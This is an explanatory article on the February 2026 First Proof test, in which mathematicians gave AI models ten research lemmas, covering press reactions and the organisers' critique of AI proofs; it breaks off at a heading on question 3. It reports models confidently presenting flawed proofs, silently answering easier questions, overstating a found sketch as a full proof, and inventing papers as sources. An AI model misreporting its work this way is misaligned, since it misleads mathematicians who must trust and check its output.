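# How the press and mathematicians reacted to the first First Proof results

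## The First Proof test of February 2026

First Proof is a project in which eleven mathematicians test whether artificial intelligence (AI) can prove statements taken from current mathematical research. On 5 February 2026 they published ten problems they had already solved, kept their solutions private, and gave AI companies and anyone else about a week to solve them. They were testing large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

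Observers drew opposite conclusions from the results. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) declared humans the winners in its headline, although it was published before the organisers had released any solutions. On 14 February, a few hours after the release, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described the same results as arguably the moment when the models finished graduate school. It also quoted an essay by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto: "It's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer."

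Some of this gap comes from timing, since the early writers had much less to go on. A good part of it comes from the design of the test, which produced no official score and let people take part under very different conditions. (None of the February verdicts describes AI as it is now. In the project's third batch of problems, in October 2026, the best system passed nine of ten, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).)

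### The organisers and their lemmas

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University conceived the project with Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, then brought in Lauren Williams of Harvard and Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley. The other seven team members are Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer, Joe Kileel, Tamara Kolda, Paul Nelson, Daniel Spielman and Shmuel Weinberger. Hairer holds a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

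They wanted a test from outside the AI industry. AI companies sometimes pay mathematicians around $5,000 for a single test problem, and Abouzaid had turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he thought the effort should be independent and public. He described this in a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). The reporter noted that none of the eleven had ties to AI companies. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), Blumberg said he wanted an honest account of what the systems can do and denied that the group was trying to show that machines will never supplant people.

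The ten problems are lemmas. A lemma is a smaller theorem that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger result. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, added that mathematicians don't usually publish lemmas as papers of their own, which is why the organisers had a supply of them that no one else had seen. A professor might hand a problem of this size to a talented graduate student. Every organiser except Ward contributed one:

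| Question | Contributor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hairer | Probability and quantum field theory: what happens to a certain random field when one adds a smooth function to it |
| 2 | Nelson | Number theory: a single function that must work for a whole family of cases at once |
| 3 | Williams | Algebraic combinatorics: a random process whose long-run behaviour follows a given formula |
| 4 | Srivastava | Roots of polynomials: an inequality about a way of combining two polynomials |
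| 5 | Blumberg | Algebraic topology: a more general version of a known way to split symmetric objects into layers |
| 6 | Spielman | Graph theory: large "light" sets of vertices |
| 7 | Weinberger | Topology: whether a certain kind of group can belong to a certain kind of closed space |
| 8 | Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry: smoothing a surface made of flat faces |
| 9 | Kileel | Tensors (multi-dimensional arrays of numbers): polynomial equations that detect a hidden structure |
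| 10 | Kolda | Numerical computation: a faster algorithm for a large system of equations |

The organisers wanted problems that called for some originality. Blumberg picked his because it generalised a published result in a natural but non-trivial way, which he thought would put it near the boundary of what AI can do. In other respects, the organisers made the test easier for the models. They kept each human proof to about five pages at most, because companies cap the length of a model's response and, Abouzaid explained, the quality of an answer degrades beyond a certain point. They also left out anything that depended on a picture, since the models were notoriously bad at visual reasoning. Kolda rewrote her question with more explicit instructions after an early version confused the models. The ten problems are therefore short, self-contained and possible to state in text. They are not a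 random sample of research mathematics, or even of lemmas, and results on them probably overstate slightly how well the models would do on whatever a mathematician happens to need next.

### An example: light sets in a graph

Question 6 is among the easier ones to explain. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. In this problem, every edge has a positive weight. If each vertex is assigned a number, each edge contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends, multiplied by the edge's weight. The sum of these contributions is a kind of total tension for the graph.

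Now choose a set $S$ of vertices and count only the edges that have both ends in $S$. For a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the set is "$\epsilon$-light" if the tension inside it is never more than $\epsilon$ times the total, whatever numbers $x$ one writes on the vertices:

$$\sum_{\text{edges } st \text{ inside } S} w_{st}(x_s - x_t)^2 \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_{\text{all edges } st} w_{st}(x_s - x_t)^2$$

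If $\epsilon$ is 0, no edge can join two vertices in $S$. If every vertex in the graph has an edge to every other, such a set has at most one vertex. For larger $\epsilon$, in that same graph with equal weights and $n$ vertices, any set of up to $\epsilon n$ vertices is $\epsilon$-light. The question was whether there is a fixed constant $c > 0$ such that every graph has an $\epsilon$-light set of at least $c\,\epsilon n$ vertices.

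Spielman's answer is yes, and his proof gives $c = 1/42$. Any graph with 42,000 vertices therefore has a 0.1-light set of at least 100 vertices. Spielman builds the set one vertex at a time while keeping two quantities within bounds. At each step, more than half of the remaining vertices would keep the first quantity within bounds, and at least half would keep the second within bounds, so at least one vertex would do both. He adds such a vertex and repeats. The hard part is finding two quantities for which this works.

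He proved the lemma around 2015, while working with Richard Peng and Yin Tat Lee on fast methods for solving linear equations, and left it out of their paper because the main results didn't need it.

### How the week worked

In December 2025 the group met in Berkeley to assemble problems. They wrote out their proofs, encrypted them and put the files online, so that nobody could read the proofs during the test and the organisers could not secretly change them afterwards. They published the problems on 5 February. The proofs became readable just before midnight on 13 February (some reports date this to early on the 14th, probably because of time zones).

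The secrecy was meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a problem's solution, or something close to it, is in a model's training data or on the internet. Contamination had spoiled earlier demonstrations. Language models tend to find forgotten proofs and present them as original. Howlett's example was a recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented literature search.

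Encryption hides only the organisers' own write-up. It doesn't hide similar theorems that other people have already published or an organiser's old notes, and participants' systems were free to search the internet. An archived copy of Hairer's website, for example, contained a sketch of the proof for question 1. Litt told Howlett that "nothing in math is totally without precedent," so it is a judgement call how close a precedent has to be before it counts as contamination.

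Participants could use any system they liked. Some used public models, while the companies also had internal models, which only the developer can run. The organisers counted an attempt as a success only if an AI system produced a proof on its own, to the standard of rigour and scholarship expected in the mathematical literature. A person could give the system the problem but could not supply a mathematical idea or isolate the core of the problem for it. A proof that meets this condition is an autonomous solution.

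Nobody enforced the condition. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers had no funding for the first batch and set up no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), written in June by the four people who ran the next batch, listed the autonomy of the February systems as "not verified" and the judging of correctness as "informal community consensus". Williams saw the difficulty as soon as the submissions came in. Once people are involved, she asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

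There is no official score, so the number of problems that AI solved depends on who is counting and which systems they include. In the organisers' own tests, public models solved two. The Harvard department reports at least six for all the systems together. Litt says "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. These figures are compatible, but a writer who cites only the first will give a very different impression of the results from one who cites only the last.

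The lowest number comes from a nearly one-shot test. In a one-shot test, a model gets the problem once, with no hints, follow-up or second try. On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave each question to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which they regarded as the best public models. One version of the prompt asked for a rigorous and complete answer, and another also told the model not to search the web. The organisers ran some questions several times and commented on the best answer, which is slightly more generous than allowing a single try, but no one pointed out a mistake to the model and asked it to try again.

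People who took part in the challenge thought one-shot testing left a lot out. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, lists "One prompt isn't enough" as its first lesson. The usual remedy is a harness, software that calls one or more models repeatedly to propose, check and revise an answer. A harness can run for days and still produce an autonomous solution, provided that no person feeds it any mathematics. A failure in a one-shot test is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do without human help. It is hard to judge how weak from the February results alone, because by Scientific American's count, the outside groups that built harnesses around the available models solved only one problem beyond the organisers' two.

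The organisers were open about how loose the test was. "We are thinking of this as an experiment," Abouzaid said on the day the results came out. "Our goal was to get feedback." They reserved the word "benchmark", meaning a test with fixed conditions and scoring so that systems can be compared fairly, for the second batch. The name also suggests an early stage. In baking, the first proof is when the dough ferments as a single mass, before the baker divides it into loaves.

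### The part of research that the test covered

Williams divides mathematical research into three stages. A mathematician first comes up with a big question that might guide the field. The mathematician then develops a framework for answering it, which includes breaking it into smaller, more tractable questions. The last stage is answering those smaller questions and proving the answers correct.

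First Proof tested only the last stage. In the interview that The Star reprinted, Williams explained that one can give a model a small, well-defined question and check the answer, but that it would be much harder to evaluate a big question or a framework that a model had come up with. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

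This limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Before a model received any of the ten questions, a person had decided what was worth asking and narrowed it to a statement with a five-page proof. Abouzaid thinks the creative part of mathematics often lies in that preliminary work, and the test could not have shown whether AI can do it, however well or badly the models performed. But mathematicians spend much of their working time proving lemmas, and a machine that did this reliably would matter a lot even if people still had to choose the questions.

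### Timeline

- **December 2025:** The organisers meet in Berkeley to assemble the problems.
- **4–5 February 2026:** They try the questions on two public models.
- **5 February:** They publish the ten problems, with the solutions encrypted.
- **7 and 9 February:** The New York Times interview and Scientific American's launch article appear.
- **13 February, just before midnight:** The solutions become readable, and the organisers post comments on their own tests.
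- **14 February:** OpenAI posts its attempts, and Scientific American reports "mixed" results.
- **20 February:** The company publishes a fuller account, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Litt's essay carries the same date.
- **14 March:** The organisers announce a second batch, with tighter controls.

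## Press coverage before the solutions were released

From 5 to 13 February, reporters could not compare any AI proof with the organisers' own. They could read the paper, *First Proof*, ask the organisers how two public models had done in early trials, and ask mathematicians for their views on AI in general. The paper contained little about results. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in the introduction that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when "given one shot to produce the answer", but gave no count there. They had chosen not to repeat a query or talk a model through its mistakes, and wrote that they would expect better answers from such a conversation.

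### The New York Times interview

The New York Times (2026) published Siobhan Roberts's interview with Hairer, Abouzaid, Williams and Kolda, conducted by video and email, on Saturday 7 February. She began with a high school student who had written to Hairer a few weeks earlier, hoping to become a mathematician but fearing that AI would soon make mathematicians useless. Hairer answered that mathematics is "actually quite 'safe'", a remark that The Star reprinted. He told Roberts that language models had become good at made-up problems, but he had not seen a plausible example of one coming up with a genuinely new idea or concept.

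First Proof could do little to test that claim. The organisers asked for proofs of well-posed lemmas, and a mathematician can prove many lemmas by combining known techniques. Ten correct proofs out of ten might not have changed Hairer's opinion, and he would have learned little about new ideas from a score of zero. He was relying on his own experience with that winter's models, which was decent evidence about those models but much weaker support for advice about a career that might last forty years.

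The organisers' accounts of what the models wrote are easier to use as evidence. In one test on Williams's problem, the model repeatedly announced a final solution, found a catch and changed the solution, in an infinite loop. Another response addressed a closely related question that she hadn't asked. Hairer complained that the models spelled out the easy steps at tedious length and gave very little detail at the crux. He compared the result to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where the argument should start and end, wanders about in between, and at some point will "stick in 'and therefore' and pray". He also found such answers painful to check because the models present them with absolute confidence.

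These are anecdotes about a few runs, and one may have been out of date when the interview appeared. Kolda told Roberts that her preliminary results were disappointing because the model had inconsistently ignored key information in parts of its answer. She had since reworded the question and was waiting for the final results. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay from later that month, Kolda reported that both public models had solved her problem.

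The findings were stated with more certainty as other people retold them. Roberts quoted the organisers' sentence that it was "not yet clear" where AI stands on research questions without an expert's help. A photo caption in The Star's reprint left out this uncertainty and stated that it takes a human to assess "just how poorly they perform". The following week, the German technology site heise online covered the interview in *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* The summary under the headline called the preliminary result "sobering" and described the experiment as a test of mathematical "creativity", although the problems covered only the last stage of research. The article also reported, as The Star's version did not, that Hairer was impressed by how confidently and correctly a model could string together known arguments and do the calculations in between, which is a considerable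 part of proving lemmas.

### Scientific American's articles of 9 and 12 February

On Monday 9 February, Howlett (2026) introduced the test to readers of Scientific American in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (also titled *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*). He concentrated on why mathematicians wanted a test of their own and did not report how the models had done in the early trials. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not part of the group, called the test "a much better experiment than any I have seen to date".

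In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and companies had announced a number of small research results. Howlett objected that none of these were controlled experiments and that Olympiad problems aren't research questions. Spielman said that almost all papers on people using language models come from the companies that make the models, and "it comes across as a bit of an advertisement."

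Abouzaid made a related complaint to the Harvard Gazette, saying that many of the celebrated demonstrations "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician". He thinks companies prefer results that can be scored automatically at scale, so they recast research questions to suit current technology, even if a mathematician would have approached them differently. The First Proof paper mentions FrontierMath, which is probably the kind of test he had in mind. It contains several hundred very hard problems, each with a whole number or formula as its answer, so a computer can mark them and a model can score well without writing a proof. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

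Neither complaint shows that any particular company result was false, but both are reasons to want a test that someone else designs, and Sutherland's praise seems right on that point. He went too far when he told Howlett that the problems could not be found in any model's training data. Abouzaid and colleagues had listed contamination they might have missed among the things they hoped to learn about. They had put each candidate question to the models and dropped it if an earlier answer turned up. This catches some cases, but a source may exist even if the models don't produce it. Within a week someone had found a partial proof of Hairer's problem in an archived copy of his website. Hairer had overlooked it when he picked the problem.

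Howlett's article also wrongly describes the exam in its first paragraph as one of "actual, unsolved problems", when the contributors had solved all ten. A system that solved every problem would only have found what eleven people already knew. Further down, Howlett wrote more modestly that success would point to a helpful tool for the tedious parts of research. Sutherland agreed, and predicted that AI's greatest effect on mathematics in 2026 would come through the daily work of ordinary mathematicians rather than through big open problems. That prediction already looked doubtful in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, as The Washington Post later recounted.

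#### The Erdős problems

Howlett returned to the subject on 12 February, three days after the launch article, in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The rest of the headline gave his answer, "It depends". Most of the article is about 1,179 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, which range from curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that number 339 looked too easy to still be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

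By February, AI tools had helped to change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, according to a web page that the mathematician Terence Tao had started. Most of this was literature search. Google's Gemini, for instance, found a remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, which the paper's author had not realised. In many other cases, a model combined existing theorems into a new or improved solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original, valid proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

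Two is a small number, and Sutherland pointed out that most Erdős problems have no wider implications, so a solution is rarely worth a journal article. But the record was longer and more varied than anything First Proof had produced by then, and it counts against the idea that the models only repeat what they have read. Sutherland thought it was a mistake to call them "just a search engine", because a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

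The article also quotes Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, whose account bears directly on what Hairer had told the Times. In January Vakil had posted a paper with two other mathematicians and two Google researchers about a problem connected to his own work. He said Google's model "really did lead us to new ideas". Hairer could fairly reply that Vakil and his co-authors had the ideas and the model only prompted them, but that reply would also show how hard his standard is to apply. He did not explain in either of his February interviews how to tell a genuinely new idea from a new combination of old ones.

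#### The state of the test in midweek

Howlett's second article has the only reporting from the middle of the test week. By Monday 9 February, people had flooded the organisers' email and social media with claimed solutions, and hundreds had joined a server on Discord, a chat platform, to discuss the problems. Williams explained that this was less exciting than it looked, because about 90% of the time a model will produce something it confidently presents as a solution. Based on her rough figure and the organisers' early score of two correct answers in ten, about seven of every nine such solutions would be wrong.

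Litt had glanced at many of the proofs in circulation and came to a similar view. He found it very impressive that the models sometimes got a problem right, but they were "generating a huge amount of garbage". AI can do well on a test even if most of its proofs are wrong. If a hundred people submit proofs of the same lemma and only five are correct, the lemma is still proved, but an expert has to read the wrong proofs to find the correct ones, and there are few experts on any one lemma. The amount of garbage was therefore good evidence of how much expert checking public models required in February 2026, but poor evidence of how many of the ten problems would be solved.

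Howlett seems to have seen this, since he warned that even by Saturday it might not be clear whether the models had won or lost. He was less careful about the wider picture. He wrote that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems, let alone replacing mathematicians, and that no major journal had yet published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of a language model. His general view was reasonable to report, since the mathematicians he quoted mostly shared it. The point about journals adds very little support, because mathematical journals often take a year or more to review a paper and, by Howlett's own account, the models had changed a great deal in the previous few months.

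### The Harvard Gazette

The Harvard Gazette, the university's news site, published "When you do the math, humans still rule" in the same period. The writer had not seen the solutions, since the article says the organisers "will reveal the solutions on Feb. 13". In the Gazette's archive, which runs from newest to oldest, the article appears just below one about a study of coffee and dementia. That study came out on 9 February, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Your Daily Coffee Might Be Protecting Your Brain From Dementia*. If the Gazette covered that study promptly, the First Proof article appeared between 5 and 9 February.

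The only result in the article comes from Abouzaid, who said the models had solved two of the ten problems in preliminary tests. Everything else in it about AI's abilities is background or opinion.

#### What Williams and Hairer claimed

The Gazette says below its headline that Williams has joined an effort "to challenge notions of AI supremacy". The phrase "AI supremacy" is the Gazette's own. It appears nowhere else in the article, and Williams doesn't respond to it in her remarks there.

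She said it was tricky to say where AI has mastered mathematics, because its capabilities "are improving all the time". For now, she said, AI is weak at creative leaps and at problems very unlike those people have already solved. She credited the models with being able to imitate earlier work and combine known results to reach a statement that follows from them, and said AI is excellent at anything algorithmic. The Gazette's writer added that such questions "do not represent the forefront of the field".

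She based this on her own use of the models. When she asked about a subject she knew little about, the answer generally seemed helpful. She began to see mistakes when she asked about subjects closer to her expertise, and on topics next to her current work, a model would sometimes cite a nonexistent paper of hers as the source of the answer. She knew these papers were invented only because the model had named her as the author. Sometimes a model also replaced her question with one it could answer from the existing literature, as it had in her First Proof test.

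This pattern suggests that non-experts will overrate the models, because they notice fewer of the mistakes. But Williams did not name the models or say when she used them, so some of her experience may have come from older or weaker systems than the two in the organisers' tests. Inventing a reference is also a different failure from getting a proof wrong, since a model could prove a lemma correctly and still attribute part of the argument to a paper that does not exist.

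Hairer was blunter, telling the Gazette that "as of now" the idea of AI replacing mathematicians "is complete nonsense in my opinion". He said this might change, but found it hard to believe that current types of model would suddenly start to produce genuinely new insights. He said the group had acted to "push back a bit" on the story that mathematics "has been solved" because a language model had done well on Olympiad problems.

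Hairer's statement about the present was well supported. Even people enthusiastic about AI that week, such as Sutherland, talked about research assistants rather than replacements. Hairer was also right that Olympiad medals don't show that a model can do research. His forecast had much less support, since his only argument for a limit on this type of model was that he hadn't seen it do better. It was in serious doubt by September, when OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years, as Tang and Zhao (2026) reported in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*.

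#### What the Gazette changed

Three details in the article make the case against AI look stronger than the organisers had made it.

- The Gazette quotes the organisers' finding that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions". In the paper, the same sentence has a condition in front of it: the system got one shot. The Times kept this condition and the Gazette left it out.
- According to the Gazette, the organisers tested only the last stage of research because the earlier stages "remain beyond the reach of AI". Williams gave the Times a different reason, which is that the last stage is the easiest to measure. Abouzaid and colleagues likewise wrote that they did not address whether AI can choose good questions or develop theories. They had left the matter open, and the Gazette reported it as settled.
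- As an example of AI's progress, the Gazette cites a Google DeepMind system that performed at silver-medal level on Olympiad problems in 2024. The gold-level result from 2025, which Howlett used, was already public.

These look like ordinary compression in a short article for general readers, and the Harvard Gazette probably didn't intend to mislead anyone. But all three make the headline seem better supported, and the missing condition is the one readers would most need to judge it. Harvard's mathematics department then reposted the headline and the article's opening paragraphs, ending with Williams's careful statement. Readers who stopped there saw her caveat, but not the figure of two out of ten or any other result.

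### Whether two out of ten meant that humans still rule

The Gazette's writer doesn't state an argument for the headline. The implied argument seems to be that mathematicians had solved all ten problems and the best AI had solved two, so mathematicians were still well ahead.

The figure of two was correct for the two public models the organisers had tried, with one or a few attempts at each question. Extending it to AI in general meant assuming that other ways of using AI would not have done much better, and in early February no one had published any evidence on that. OpenAI and Google had internal models that the organisers could not test. Nobody had reported what happens when a person points out an error and asks the model to try again, though Abouzaid and colleagues expected it to help. Nobody had reported results from a harness either.

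Some of these assumptions held up better than others. Outside groups using harnesses solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the organisers' preliminary tests, so the early score was a fairly good guide to what the public could do that week. But Google and OpenAI together solved eight, at least partially, according to Scientific American. The magazine listed better unreleased models, better internal harnesses and undisclosed human help as possible reasons for the gap. If any of these explanations is right, the preliminary tests could not have shown how well the companies would do.

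The human score of ten out of ten was guaranteed, because the organisers only accepted problems that mathematicians had already solved. Each specialist had chosen a problem, worked on it for as long as necessary and been free to drop it if it proved too hard. No one asked Hairer to solve the question on tensors or Kolda to solve the one on symplectic geometry. The models were given all ten problems, which came from a range of fields that no single person has mastered.

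The one-week deadline makes the comparison look even odder. Williams told Scientific American that the organisers had chosen it carefully, and that it was less time than she and a co-author had needed for her own problem. Howlett inferred that a week was probably too short for people working without AI. If so, a mathematician who tried the problems under the same conditions as the models might well have solved fewer than two. No team of specialists tried them under those conditions, though one would presumably have done better.

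The sample was also small. Even if the ten problems had been drawn at random from all the lemmas in current research, two successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The problems weren't drawn at random, either. Over a few weeks the organisers had tried about 20 questions on a succession of public models, partly to find the boundary between what the models could and could not do, and then kept ten. Their stated criteria for keeping a question did not include the models having failed on it, but people who are looking for a boundary tend to choose questions close to it, so the share that a model solves depends heavily on which questions they try.

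So the headline does not follow from the test. The organisers' results support a much narrower claim, such as that two public AI models fail most of a set of ten research problems at the first attempt. "Humans still rule" is easier to defend as a remark about the profession in early February 2026. People chose the questions and built the theories, and the mathematicians whom reporters interviewed that week generally thought this would continue for some time. They based that view on their experience, and First Proof had not yet added much evidence for it. The mood at Harvard changed later that year. On 20 November its Faculty of Arts and Sciences covered a public event with Williams and Tao under the headline *In a dark moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao says future is "quite bright".

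### Second titles and industry sponsorship

In late February, Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, published Kolda's essay in his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*. In his introduction and footnotes, he pointed out that two of the press articles had circulated under a second title.

The Times published its interview as "These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test", and a notice from the Stanford Department of Mathematics, *Professor Mohammed Abouzaid featured in New York Times Article*, gives the same title. When Harris first searched for the interview on Google, he found the title "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I." He blamed an "incorrigible editor" who had missed the point of the project. The organisers had in fact tried to avoid training A.I. They had encrypted their proofs and switched off the setting that lets companies train models on users' conversations.

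Harris's other example was Scientific American's article on the Erdős problems. The title "AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math" appeared above the piece and in its web address. Harris thought this title was closer to the "San Francisco consensus", a phrase he takes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for the industry's very high expectations of AI. He invited his readers to guess why an editor would choose it.

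The titles may differ because news sites often write one headline for the page and another for search engines and web addresses, where the headline tends to be a plain statement containing the important words. Scientific American's launch article also has two titles, but there the headline on the page, about a "major challenge to AI", is more combative than the one in the address, which announces a new exam. The second Erdős title isn't false. "Uncovers" is a good word for what was mostly literature search, and Sawhney did tell Howlett that AI was going to change the subject. Harris was right that many people see only a title and that these titles gave them a different impression from the articles. But he had no evidence that anyone changed them to please the industry, and the Gazette's headline that month erred against the industry.

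Harris also thought that the coverage as a whole had a "markedly different" tone from what he was used to. He wrote that this was because reporters could, for once, cover an event about mathematics and AI that the industry had not paid for. His explanation is plausible, since the organisers were independent of the AI companies and reporters included criticisms, such as Spielman's remark about advertising, that would be unlikely to appear in a company's announcement.

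The organisers were independent of the industry but not neutral, and they were almost the only sources in two of the articles. Roberts interviewed four of them, and the Gazette quoted three and no one outside the group. They had told the Times that they hoped to correct the claim that AI had "solved" mathematics, which they feared would deter students and research funders. That's a respectable aim, but it gave them a reason to stress what the models get wrong. Howlett's Erdős article drew on a wider group, some of whom had ties to AI companies that could bias them the other way. Sawhney had taken leave from Columbia to work for OpenAI, and Carlo Pagano, who had worked on Erdős problems with Google DeepMind, was starting a joint position there that week. Howlett mentioned both appointments. Harris, though irritated with the editors, thought the mathematicians' comments in Howlett's articles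 accurately showed how ambivalent the profession was.

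## What the organisers found in the AI proofs

When their solutions became readable on 13 February, the organisers also published comments on how public AI models had handled each question. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote that they hoped to help specialists assess such answers. Their comments are the most detailed expert reaction to the first batch, and the first to discuss particular AI proofs at any length.

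The answers came from the organisers' tests of Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Both prompts, with and without the instruction not to search the web, told the model that the question had an answer and asked for a proof to the standards of the mathematical literature. Only questions 9 and 10 received a correct answer. (The comments don't cover the internal systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were running on the same questions.)

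Each contributor commented on the answers to their own question. They were the people best able to find mistakes, but they knew the answers came from AI, and no second referee checked their verdicts. They mostly described the best answer they had seen and mentioned the others in passing, without giving the number of runs, so their comments are good evidence of how the models went wrong but poor evidence of how often they did.

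### Proofs that broke down at the hard step

Four of the eight failures fit Hairer's complaint to the Times that the models hurried past the crux.

The clearest case is Nelson's question 2, which asks for a single function $W$ that works for a family of cases. In some attempts the model chose a different $W$ for each case. Nelson wrote that this version is much easier and that its solution is well known. The model only sometimes pointed out that it had solved a weaker problem.

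ChatGPT's best attempt got further. It found a suitable $W$ and reduced the problem, as Nelson had, to the key point of the proof, which is finding a second function for which a certain integral is not zero. ChatGPT tried to choose the function so that the quantity inside the integral would be constant wherever it wasn't zero, because then nothing could cancel. That can't work in general, because even in the simplest case the integral is a Gauss sum, whose terms typically vary. ChatGPT had justified its choice with what it called a standard result, but Nelson found that the condition in this result never holds.

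Abouzaid's question 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, four of which meet at every corner. The two best answers correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human proof. They went wrong when they joined the local pieces. One assumed that the regions around the corners and the regions around the edges could be kept apart, although every edge ends at a corner. The other smoothed the corners first, which changed the shape of the surface near the edges, so its method for the edges no longer applied.

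Abouzaid could tell that there had to be a gap before he found it, because the proof put each corner and edge into a standard position without checking that these choices were compatible. He still had to read one of the answers carefully to locate the error. He thought both proofs could be repaired with a lot of calculation, whereas his own proof was designed to avoid most of that work and to extend to other spaces. Both attempts at question 8 therefore failed, but the line between a failed proof and an incomplete one is partly a matter of taste. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that experts disagreed about whether Google DeepMind's own answer gave enough detail at the same step.

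The attempts on question 4 were much weaker. Srivastava had asked for a proof of an inequality about a way of combining two polynomials with only real roots. Only one answer, from ChatGPT, addressed polynomials of degree four and above. It collected standard facts over three pages, then tried to imitate a known proof of a similar inequality for random variables. That proof relates a quantity for the sum of two variables to the same quantity for each variable. ChatGPT looked only at the combined polynomial and never used the corresponding quantities for the original two. It then made a false claim and asserted, without details, that a calculation would finish the proof.

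Srivastava also noticed that the argument never used the fact that combining the polynomials keeps their roots real. Any valid proof must use it, because the inequality is false for polynomials in general. A specialist can reject a proof for such an omission without checking every line, but someone who doesn't know that the general version is false would have to find the bad step.

On question 6, about light sets in a graph, Gemini made some correct statements but was very vague about how to finish. Spielman thought it unlikely that the approach could be turned into a proof. ChatGPT wrote that it could not answer the question and instead offered the smaller result that the constant $c$, if it exists, is at most 1/2. This is correct and easy to check on a graph with two vertices and one edge. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, a light set in that graph can contain at most one vertex, so $2c\epsilon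 \le 1$, and letting $\epsilon$ approach 1 gives $c \le 1/2$.

ChatGPT's reply looked less impressive than Gemini's at first, but it was more useful because a reader could trust all of it. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that AIs could "spit out confident proofs to every problem". That may be true of the two models together, but not of ChatGPT alone.

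AI proofs in the second batch had the same flaw as those from these two models. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues reported that referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over difficult ones.

### False lemmas and bad sources

Some of the other proofs failed because they relied on false claims. Weinberger's question 7 asks whether a certain kind of group can belong to a certain kind of closed space. The models relied on the same false lemma with and without web search. The lemma concerns the Lefschetz number, which is calculated from a map of a space to itself. On a suitable finite space, this number is zero whenever the map moves every point. The models claimed this for a wider class of spaces. Weinberger's counterexample shifts every point of the real line by the same distance, yet the Lefschetz number as the models defined it is −1.

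Other attempts assumed that if one space covers another twice, it must have twice the other's Euler characteristic, a number that summarises the shape of a space. This holds for finite spaces, but Weinberger described an infinite space that has Euler characteristic 1, as does its double cover. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in an answer from one version of their agent.

Weinberger's most serious objection was that correcting the lemma would not have fixed the proofs. They used only two general properties of the space, and a mathematician named Fowler had already published a paper constructing spaces with both properties and with groups of the kind in question. An argument from those two properties alone would therefore rule out spaces that exist, so a correct proof would need a new idea.

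In question 1, Hairer asked whether a random field from quantum field theory remains comparable to itself after a smooth function is added, meaning that the same events have probability zero for the original and shifted fields. In three dimensions, it does not. Some runs started from the claim that the field is comparable in this sense to a simpler one, the free field, which is true in two dimensions but false in three. The model then reasoned correctly from this false premise to the wrong answer.

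In another run, ChatGPT found the note on Hairer's website that sketched a proof. It quoted the note and claimed that the note contained a detailed proof, but the sketch was very short and ChatGPT did not fill in the missing steps. The prompt had asked for a proof that met a journal's standards, and a journal would not accept this answer.

The models also made up sources. Some answers to Blumberg's question 5 cited a well-known paper for lemmas it doesn't contain, and one attributed the whole result to an invented paper. (Talking to Columbia News a week later, Blumberg remembered "a bunch" of answers that invented whole papers.) Still, the best answers to this question were among the better failed attempts. They gave an essentially correct formula and followed the outline of a published proof of an easier case, as Blumberg and his co-authors had done, but some details were missing or garbled.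 Blumberg said he would have considered such work a good start from a graduate student.

The score of two out of ten does not distinguish that answer from ChatGPT's attempt on question 4, which Srivastava could not make sense of. The difference would matter a lot to a mathematician who wanted help with a proof, since the first answer might save some work and the second would only waste time.

### Question 3: an answer that works for everything

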